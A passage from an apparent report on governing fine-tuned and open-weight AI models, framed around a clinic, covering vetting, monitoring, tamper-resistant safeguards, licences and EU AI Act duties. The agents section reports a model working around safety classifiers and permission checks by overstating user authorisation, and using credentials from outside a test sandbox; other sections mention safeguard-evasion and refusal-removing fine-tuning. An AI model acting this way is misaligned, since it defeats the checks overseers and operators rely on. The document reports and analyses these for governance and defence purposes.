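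It is not known whether vetting reduces misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft describe their vetting programmes but do not give misuse rates from before and after the programmes began, or for vetted and unvetted users. Anthropic has instead published figures on how often its safeguards interrupt users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that safeguards activate in under 5% of sessions on average, and Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, but a count of blocks cannot confirm this because it includes both harmless and harmful requests.

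A convincing study would compare confirmed misuse among similar users with and without vetting. It would also need to track rejected applicants, because some may have moved to another provider or an open-weight model. Until someone runs such a study, the case for vetting rests on plausible reasoning.

### Permissions inside the customer's organisation

After a provider approves the clinic, the clinic must still decide which of its staff and programs get access. OpenAI's Daybreak settings can keep an approval narrow. An owner of the organisation's account must switch the programme on for a named project, and a project owner cannot do so alone. With some models, each request must also specify the looser safeguards, or the standard ones apply.

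The clinic could likewise loosen the self-harm filter only for the deployment that reads patients' messages and keep the stricter default for the one that helps staff write newsletters. If an employee later connected a new program to the newsletter deployment, that program would start with the stricter filter.

A named person must also be responsible for the model. At the clinic this might be the practice manager, who would approve each release and could switch the model off without calling a meeting. A senior nurse would judge how the model does on the medical tests, and the technician who deploys the model could not edit its training file. A small clinic may have too few people to separate every role, but it can require two people to agree before a new version reaches patients.

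### Starting with a pilot

A cautious pilot might cover only questions about repeat prescriptions, with a nurse reading every draft. The clinic would decide beforehand how long the pilot lasts and which mistakes would end it early.

The nurse's attention matters more than one might expect. If a nurse catches a dangerous draft with probability *d*, and misses are independent, the average number that reach patients before the first catch is

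(1 − *d*)/*d*

That is about 0.1 dangerous replies with *d* at 90%, one at 50% and four at 20%. The formula does not include the number of messages a day, so a smaller pilot does not change this average and only spreads the dangerous replies over a longer period.

A smaller pilot does help with faults that nurses fail to recognise and that emerge only when a patient complains or falls ill. If such a fault occurs in a share *r* of replies, the model answers *n* messages a day and the fault takes *t* days to emerge, the model sends about *r* × *n* × *t* faulty replies before then. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies and takes two weeks to emerge would affect about four replies at 300 messages a day, but only 0.4 at 30.

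The clinic can estimate *d* by adding deliberately faulty drafts to the nurses' queue, provided the software cannot send them. It should repeat this after a few months, because a nurse who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully.

The results of a successful pilot apply only to the configuration that the clinic tried. Microsoft advises customers to evaluate again when prompts change, new data comes in, someone fine-tunes the model or usage patterns shift. Extending the service from repeat prescriptions to new symptoms would be a shift in usage, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

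### An assistant, a chatbot and an agent

The clinic could use the same tuned model to draft replies for nurses, talk directly to patients on its website, or manage appointments as an agent, and the risks of these uses differ a great deal.

| | Internal assistant | Public chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the text it reads | Staff, and patients through staff | Anyone | Staff, patients and the documents or systems it opens |
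| Who can catch a mistake first | A nurse | The patient | Possibly nobody until the effects appear |
| Most useful limits | Approval of each draft | Narrow subjects, limits on use, transfer to a nurse | Few tools, confirmation of serious actions, caps on activity |
| What remains after shutdown | Replies already sent | Advice already given | Changes already made in other systems |

A nurse's approval is the strongest control on an internal assistant, but only if nurses have time to read the drafts. If the clinic expects each nurse to approve two drafts a minute, the drafts will go out under a nurse's name with little more review than a public chatbot's replies get.

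A clinic's public chatbot needs to handle people who test its limits as well as people who are ill. The clinic could restrict it to opening hours, prescriptions and appointments, and give it access to a patient's records only after that patient has signed in. The clinic could also cap the number of messages from one visitor, which slows down anyone searching for a weakness. The chatbot should hand anyone who reports urgent symptoms over to a person, and the clinic must make sure someone is available at night.

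An agent can cause harm without writing anything objectionable, for instance by cancelling the wrong appointment. Instructions are not a sufficient safeguard, because a model may ignore them to finish its task. In internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a similar rate, a service with a million completions could still have dozens of such cases.

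Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Because this behaviour can differ so much between two versions of a model, the clinic should test its restrictions again whenever it changes version. Neither figure predicts how often an agent would bypass the restrictions in a properly secured clinic.

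The safest restrictions are enforced outside the model. If an agent's login has no permission to change prescriptions, the agent cannot change them, however it interprets its instructions. A clinic might let the agent view free appointments and book one for the patient it is dealing with, while a receptionist confirms every cancellation. The clinic could also limit the agent to 20 bookings an hour, so that a fault that took three hours to discover would affect at most 60 bookings.

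### How abuse monitoring finds patterns

Microsoft scores possible misuse over time using the results of its content classifiers, how often harmful material appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. Repeated attempts to get around safeguards raise the score. A language model may review a sample of the suspicious messages, and authorised employees may check them if the automated result is too uncertain. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

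Weak signals can become strong evidence when they accumulate. Suppose one account in 10,001 belongs to an attacker, which gives odds of 1 to 10,000, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest customer to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds only to 1 to 5,000. With 15 independent requests of this kind, they become

(1/10,000) × 2^15 ≈ 3.3

or more than three to one that the customer is an attacker. A filter that judged each request separately would have had no good reason to block any of them.

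Real requests are rarely independent, and 15 versions of one question are much weaker evidence than 15 different questions. The comparison also has to suit the customer, since messages about self-harm are routine at a clinic. A provider that knows what the clinic does can interpret the pattern more fairly, so the clinic should state its purpose accurately when it applies for access.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that may become visible only across many requests. To find such misuse, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use Fable, Mythos or future models of similar ability. Reviewing requests over time can also expose a stolen account. If the clinic's login suddenly sent thousands of programming requests at night, each might be harmless, but together they would look very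 different from the clinic's usual requests.

The clinic needs its own logs of the model version, the standing instruction, the documents retrieved, the draft and the nurse's corrections, because abuse monitoring will not check whether the model gives good medical advice. If nurses normally correct 10% of 1,500 drafts a week, the clinic should expect about 150 corrections, with a standard deviation of about 12. A week with 190 corrections would be well outside normal variation, though the clinic would have to read the drafts to learn whether the model or the patients had changed.

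### The cost of switching off human review

The clinic may have no right to let a provider's employees read its patients' messages. If Microsoft approves modified monitoring, it does not store the messages for human review or carry out that review. The clinic can confirm that storage is off by checking that the "ContentLogging" property in its Azure settings is "false". Automated systems may still review messages as they pass through.

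This protects patients' privacy, but Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers, who can recognise, for example, that a disturbing exchange is a nurse helping a patient. Without stored messages, Microsoft also cannot check earlier conversations when it discovers a new type of misuse, and the clinic might have to use its own records to answer a false accusation. If the automated review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the clinic's access or ask it to turn human review back on.

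Until recently, OpenAI and Anthropic handled this conflict differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to keep offering zero retention, while Anthropic had a 30-day retention rule for businesses using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies have since developed systems that let the customer hold the stored messages while software searches them for patterns.

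OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its system, Private Safety Processing, in which the company receives the category and severity of an alert but not the messages behind it. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content in an appeal. OpenAI can still act against the account, but it has less information to judge whether the alert was right.

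Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic sends alerts to the customer, whose staff can review them. This suits a hospital or bank with trained investigators, who also know the business better than Anthropic does. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, or if the person reading the alerts is involved in the misuse. A small clinic may have nobody qualified to investigate the alerts. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable, while real-time classifiers continue to check all traffic.

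Neither company has published results that compare these systems with ordinary human review. The systems preserve more information than deleting every message immediately would, but how much misuse they miss is unknown.

### Incidents and rollback

If a nurse finds a draft that tells a patient to double a missed dose, the practice manager should be able to stop the model immediately and return to replies written entirely by nurses. The clinic should then save the relevant logs, search sent replies for similar advice and contact the patients who received it. It should do this before investigating why the model made the mistake, because patients may be acting on the advice.

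To roll back, the clinic needs to restore the complete earlier configuration, including the model, instructions, documents, filter settings and tools, because the fault may have come from a new document or a rewritten instruction. It should also rerun its tests, as medical guidance may have changed since the earlier version was in use. The earlier model may be unavailable if the provider has retired its base model, and the clinic could find this out before an emergency by rehearsing the rollback.

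Rollback stops new mistakes but does not reverse those the agent has already made. If an agent has cancelled 40 appointments, someone must use its log to restore them, and some of the slots may already have gone to other patients. Before giving an agent a tool, the clinic should know how to undo each action the tool allows and require a person's approval for any that cannot be undone.

Sometimes the provider withdraws the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June 2026, after a technique for evading Fable's safeguards prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the models had returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A clinic that depends on a hosted model needs enough staff to manage without it for weeks. But the power to withdraw a model is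 also a safeguard, which a provider loses once customers have downloaded the weights.

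## Protecting models whose weights the customer holds

After a customer downloads a model's weights, the developer can't change that copy, take it back or see how anyone uses it. Developers can make a model safer before they release it, and they can attach conditions and safety information to the download. These measures help customers keep the model safe but do much less to stop people who want a dangerous one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether developers should release the weights of their most capable models.

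### What the developer loses

Suppose the clinic downloads gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. It needs only 16 GB of memory, so the clinic can run it on its own computer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release, even if someone fine-tunes the model to cause harm. Businesses that want the protections built into OpenAI's own products may have to add them themselves.

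The clinic now decides whether to run a content filter, and no provider watches for misuse. If the clinic fine-tunes the model on its own machines, OpenAI does not run its 13-category release test on the result. OpenAI also cannot correct a fault in copies that people already have. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone install it.

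The clinic can replace much of what it has lost. Some developers publish filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, that customers can run alongside open-weight models. The clinic can also keep its own logs and run its own tests. But anyone who wants harmful answers can leave the filter out.

An open-weight model doesn't have to run on the customer's own machines. If the clinic uses gpt-oss through a hosting company, that company controls the endpoint, the address where the clinic's software sends its requests. The host can filter messages, monitor use and close the account.

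| Control | Closed model from a provider | Open-weight model on a host's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | The provider sets the limits | The host sets the limits | The customer decides |
| Abuse monitoring | The provider | The host | Nobody outside the customer |
| Withdrawal | The provider can end access | The host can end access to its own service | Nobody can recall existing copies |
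| Testing after fine-tuning | The provider can require it | The host can require it if it runs the training | The customer decides |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the host's instructions over the customer's, and the customer's over the user's. In one test of whether a user's message could override a condition set at the host's level, the larger gpt-oss model kept to the condition 78% of the time, the smaller one 64%, and OpenAI's closed o4-mini 92%. A host therefore needs a filter outside the model as well as instructions to the model. The host's controls also apply only while the customer uses its service, and some hosts give customers the tuned weights.

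### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still contain the answer, and later fine-tuning can make the model give it. Developers can try to prevent this by removing the relevant material from the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the full collection. The researchers used biology related to biological threats as a relatively harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A language model drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and the researchers used it to find similar documents in the training data. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the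 main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared about half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of the documents in that stage. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test that gave four options per question. Guessing at random should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also prepared a second version of 1,076 questions, in which a model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance.

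The researchers then deliberately fine-tuned the models on the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, which was more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning matters more to the clinic, and the researchers tested this by training on Wikipedia text. This training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains an existing model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

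O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But their general knowledge scores left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the material they had removed. A clinic that answers questions about infections would have to test the model on those subjects itself. The filter also removed many harmless documents, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little.

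Filtering training data provides little protection when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the information, but no model withstood further fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

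How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right text with a search engine gains little from having a model read it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that knows a subject may find and use information better than one that doesn't. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

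O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the 10,000 steps are a modest barrier in themselves, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. Good training data may be harder to get. The set they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material would probably require scarcer expertise, and nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

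Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models did not reliably resist later tampering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while being rude or complying with a harmful request needs no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering could prevent a model from learning a dangerous laboratory technique, but it would not stop a clinic's model from learning to reassure patients with chest pain.

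OpenAI had less success when it filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology data sets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without those cuts. One possible reason is that halving a data set removes few facts completely, since a fact that appears in 1,000 documents may still appear in 500. Casper and colleagues also suggest that the details of the filtering matter, and say it is unclear whether larger models need more of it. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore good evidence that thorough filtering can work in a small model, but developers of much larger models can't assume the same result.

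### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Most developers have already trained their models on unfiltered data, so researchers have also looked for ways to make an existing model's safeguards harder to remove. One common approach is to simulate an attack during safety training. If *w* is the model's weights and *w*′ is what they become after a short simulated attack, training minimises something like

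*L*(safe and useful) + λ*P*(*w*′)

The first part keeps the released model safe and useful. *P* is a penalty for the outcome the developer wants to avoid after an attack, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) divides 15 such defences into two groups by aim. "Anchoring" defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences are meant to make the model lose its general abilities as it learns that behaviour, leaving the attacker with a useless model. A self-destruction defence could be a problem for honest customers if a file of messages about overdoses triggered it. A developer would have to show that ordinary medical fine-tuning leaves the model working.

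With both kinds, the developer must choose the defence before release, and the attacker can then study the model and decide how much effort to spend. A defence that holds against the short attack in the developer's simulation may fail against a longer one.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, under three training settings. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after continued fine-tuning than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale that measures how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. In one setting, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

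A defence called VAA gave the best result, keeping harmfulness low on one model, Zephyr-7B-β, at every point the researchers measured. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost ability, so the harmfulness score overstates what the attacker would have gained. These defences can therefore delay an attack or make it more expensive, but a developer could not safely rely on them to release a dangerous model.

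*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a broader independent test, reached a similar conclusion. It measured the worst result for each of 21 open-weight models across nine kinds of tampering, counting an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general ability test. Every model exceeded 0.74 on the same harmfulness scale, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. The worst case matters for open weights because an attacker can also keep trying until something works, but it does not show how often an ordinary customer would damage a model by accident.

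Early claims for these defences looked better partly because of how researchers tested them. In a review that compares developers' claims with outside tests, Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but the best result in tests by other groups is several hundred steps. *TamperBench* concentrates on refusals, not on models with filtered pre-training data, so it neither confirms nor contradicts *Deep Ignorance*. Stephen Casper is also an author of both papers, and tests of the filtered models by an unconnected group would strengthen the case for filtering.

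### Testing the worst case before release

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, so it needs to know how dangerous others could make the model. The usual tests of whether a model refuses requests cannot measure this.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tested what a capable attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought it might reach a dangerous level. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed o3 and the leading open-weight models of the time.

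Overall, the altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, it scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some tests and about the same on others. An internal safety group at OpenAI agreed that the model had not reached the High level, and the findings contributed to the decision to release it. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the study. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

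Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so those models' worst-case abilities may have been higher than the comparison suggests. If so, gpt-oss's release would look less consequential. On the other hand, such tests find only the dangers that testers manage to bring out, and someone may find a better technique years later, when the model will still be available.

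Comparing a new model only with those already available can also allow risk to grow in small steps. If every developer may release a model that scores up to 2 points above the best open-weight model on some measure of danger, ten releases could raise the highest score by 20 points without breaking the rule. OpenAI's fixed High level guards against this, as long as the company does not raise that level as models improve.

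Few developers report tests like OpenAI's. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model or model family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released open-weight language models that year. Six organisations mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after deliberate tampering, and none reported training a model to resist tampering. The developers may have done more than they described, but customers have no way of knowing.

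None of the ten reported a staged release either. A developer could first offer the model to a small group, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers, and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. The developer could then still decide to withhold the weights, which it cannot recall after publication.

### Licences, platform rules and safety cards

After releasing a model, a developer can influence its use largely through its accompanying documents and the website that distributes it. A licence sets out what people may legally do with the model, an acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, and a model card describes how the model works and where it may fail.

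Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the model cards for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two models had one, and 85% stated a licence. About 75% included some safety information, but this was often a general warning that didn't describe what the developer had tested. More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation.

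Only 21.2% of the models sampled had an acceptable use policy. This figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, another 19.2% of the sample, because their cards and licences do not mention the usage policy that Alibaba publishes elsewhere. Including them would raise the share to about 40%, but a customer who reads only the download page would not learn of the Qwen policy.

Even a prominent policy may have little legal force. About 61% of the models had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0, which gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work. Chae and colleagues argue that these rights leave no room for a separate list of forbidden uses. OpenAI releases gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy, so the same doubt would apply. Such licences also rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers a model's weights, since a computer produces them. A use policy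 would need some other basis, such as a contract, but American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that users could reach only through a link and never agreed to.

Chae and colleagues propose three changes. The first is a revised Apache licence that explicitly refers to models and their outputs and includes the use policy. The second is a standard form for use policies, which developers would adopt. The third is a safety card, on which developers would state what other models had influenced theirs, how they had trained its safety behaviour, and what went wrong in realistic tests of misuse.

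The safety card would be most useful to honest customers. If the clinic planned to fine-tune someone else's adapted version of Qwen, it would want to know which model had written that version's training examples, because harmful traits can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. A card could also warn that an earlier customer had removed the model's refusals. Today this information can be lost when someone copies or adapts a model and publishes it under a new name.

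It is less clear who would enforce the proposals. A developer that learned of a breach could sue a known company for breaking a well-written licence. But the developer can't monitor private copies, and an anonymous user in another country has little to fear from a lawsuit. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest adding other measures, such as asking people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, letting users report violations, and having platforms remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

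Hugging Face or a similar platform could certainly refuse a model without a safety card, but checking whether a card was true would be much harder. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025. Spending one minute on each would take over 33,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Casper and colleagues report that platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Even after a platform removes a model, existing copies stay in circulation, and the same person can upload it elsewhere.

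Software might eventually make this easier by tracing an altered model back to its original. Researchers can test whether one model came from another by comparing their weights, but checking a whole platform this way would take millions of comparisons. They can also hide watermarks in the weights, though ordinary changes such as fine-tuning may make them undetectable.

Customers may have more power here than developers. A hospital group or insurer could refuse to buy any system built on a model without a safety card, and a supplier that lied on the card would risk losing the contract and its reputation. Such demands would encourage honest companies to keep better records but would not affect people who download a model to misuse it. Chae and colleagues recognise that nobody has yet measured whether better documents and licences reduce misuse.

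### The dispute over open weights

The first argument for open weights is that they let outsiders scrutinise a model. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, independent researchers could study a system close to the best of its time. Such access is useful in research on fine-tuning, because researchers who hold the weights can look inside a model, repeat each other's experiments and measure how training changes it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service hides much of this from them.

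Privacy and local control matter more to the clinic. With its own copy of the model, it does not have to send patients' messages to another company or ask that company to switch off human review. It can also keep the same model for as long as it likes. Customers who depend on hosted models can lose access to a model or service, as shown by OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service and the sudden loss of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

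Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, applies this argument to whole countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips AI requires. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. For most other countries, adapting an open-weight model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending data to a foreign provider. Gomes argues that if governments restricted open weights without offering a safe alternative, people would turn to smuggled hardware, unapproved tools and less regulated suppliers, and authorities could see less of what they did.

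Some of the evidence for this shift is indirect. Gomes cites an American case involving at least $160 million of smuggled AI chips, which shows that people evade restrictions but not that the restrictions have no effect. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those employees broke their employers' rules while open-weight models were freely available, so the survey does not show what would happen if governments restricted them.

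Supporters of restriction point to misuse that has already occurred. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to the research that Casper and colleagues review. People have also published thousands of open-weight language models after deliberately disabling their safeguards. Both findings are evidence of demand for such models, but the number of language models does not indicate how much harm followed or whether the same people could have caused it by other means.

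Future models are a greater concern. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that gap holds, abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve for vetted cybersecurity specialists could be available to anyone within about a year, and the vetting would protect the public only until then.

Gomes agrees that open weights allow people to remove safeguards but, like Henderson and colleagues, points out that fine-tuning can do the same to closed models. But the provider of a closed model keeps the controls that a developer loses when customers download the weights. Gomes would like to move some of that control into hardware, using chips that can provide proof of what they are running and an international supervisory body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This system might preserve local use while exposing the largest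 abuses, but it would take years to build, and existing chips would lack the necessary features. Small models on desktop computers would be especially hard to cover.

Much of the disagreement is about how much open weights add to what people could do anyway. For a given harmful task, the added risk is

*P*(success with open weights) − *P*(success with the best alternative)

The alternative might be a search engine, an older open-weight model or a closed model with its usual safeguards. Researchers could estimate the difference by giving similar groups of people harmless tasks that require the same skills, with each group using a different tool. If people with the altered open-weight model did no better than the others, the case for restricting that model would be weak. A large advantage would support restriction, especially if it appeared among people with little training.

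Incident reports could help if investigators recorded which model the offender used, whether someone had altered it and what else was available. To test the argument about dependence, researchers could follow organisations that lose access to a model and count how many switch to a supervised service, switch to an unsupervised one or stop using AI. OpenAI's gradual closure of fine-tuning would be a good chance to study this. It would also help to know how many important flaws outside researchers found only because they had the weights, and whether supervised access would have been enough to find them.

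Until such evidence exists, a developer must also consider that it can postpone a release but not undo one. Waiting is most valuable when the model is much more capable than any open-weight rival and could help people cause serious harm. If a similar model is already public, holding back another does little to prevent misuse and denies organisations like the clinic a useful choice.

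## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely takes on the legal duties of the model's developer. It is more likely to become responsible for the product it builds with the model, depending on what the product does, even if the company did little training. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems, which are working products such as a clinic's software for sorting patients' messages. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends the Act to companies based outside the EU that offer models or systems there.

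### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The provider of a general-purpose model is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company must document how it made the model, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the provider must also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties.

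A downstream modifier, meaning a person or company that changes a model someone else developed, becomes a provider only after a significant change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains, the Commission assumes that a change is significant when the modification uses more than one third of the computing that went into training the original model. Developers often keep that figure secret. A modifier who doesn't know it and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead:

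- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. The copyright policy and the public summary also need to cover only the added training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. This wider scope makes sense because a tester cannot examine the new training separately from the model's existing abilities.

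Sources give different dates for the guidelines that contain these rules, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's page gives 18 July 2025, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) discussed them that summer. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another.

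The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them takes a risk. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) describes the one-third figure as indicative and notes that the Commission may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

### How far below the threshold most fine-tuning falls

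The guidelines' annex, by the European Commission (2025), offers two ways to estimate training compute, one from the hardware and the other from the model's architecture. A common approximation of the second kind is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens that the model processes in training. For each token, calculating the prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

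Suppose a company fully fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens. That takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

which is roughly 8,000 times below the lower of the two fixed thresholds. The clinic's job would be smaller still. If each of its 600 examples has 300 tokens and training makes three passes, the model processes 540,000 tokens.

| Full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion weights | Operations | Compared with the lower fixed threshold |
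|---|---|---|
| The clinic's 600 replies, three passes | 2.3 × 10^17 | About 147,000 times below |
| 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | About 8,000 times below |
| 79 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10^22 | Roughly at the threshold |

If the modifier knows the original compute and uses full fine-tuning, they only need to compare token counts, because *N* is the same as in the original training and cancels out. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need more than 5 trillion to cross the one-third threshold. Very few companies outside the large AI laboratories have that much text or could pay for the computing. LoRA takes somewhat fewer operations per token because it does not calculate updates for the original weights.

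A relative threshold can also give odd results. If a developer used 10^26 operations, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 before meeting the one-third criterion, which is more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk. The rule is also stricter for modifiers who know less. If they cannot find out or estimate the developer's figure, their threshold is ten times lower.

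### What the high threshold leaves out

The amount of computing used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether it has made a model less safe. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and a run that small would be far below the compute threshold.

The European Commission says it set the threshold so high to support innovation. It wants most fine-tuning and minor adaptation to fall outside the providers' duties, so that developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. This reasoning is sound for paperwork, because customers have tuned a great many models and documenting each one separately would have helped hardly anyone. A small training run also adds little new data to summarise.

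That reason is weaker where safety is concerned. The underlying test includes systemic risk, so someone who removes the refusals from a very capable model could in principle change it significantly with a tiny training run. The Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases. But it also says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third compute threshold, and few customers would conclude from this that fine-tuning on ten examples made them providers. China's rules on training data, by contrast, apply to fine-tuning as well as pre-training and have no compute threshold.

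### A new purpose can matter more than new weights

The clinic could be 147,000 times below the threshold for models and still have substantial duties because of its system's purpose. The AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. It also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Software that drafts replies about opening hours is unlikely to qualify as high-risk, but software that labels patients' messages "urgent", "today" or "routine" might count as emergency triage, and possibly as a medical device.

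A company that builds a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name is the provider. Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of a system that someone else built if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system,
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, or
- gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

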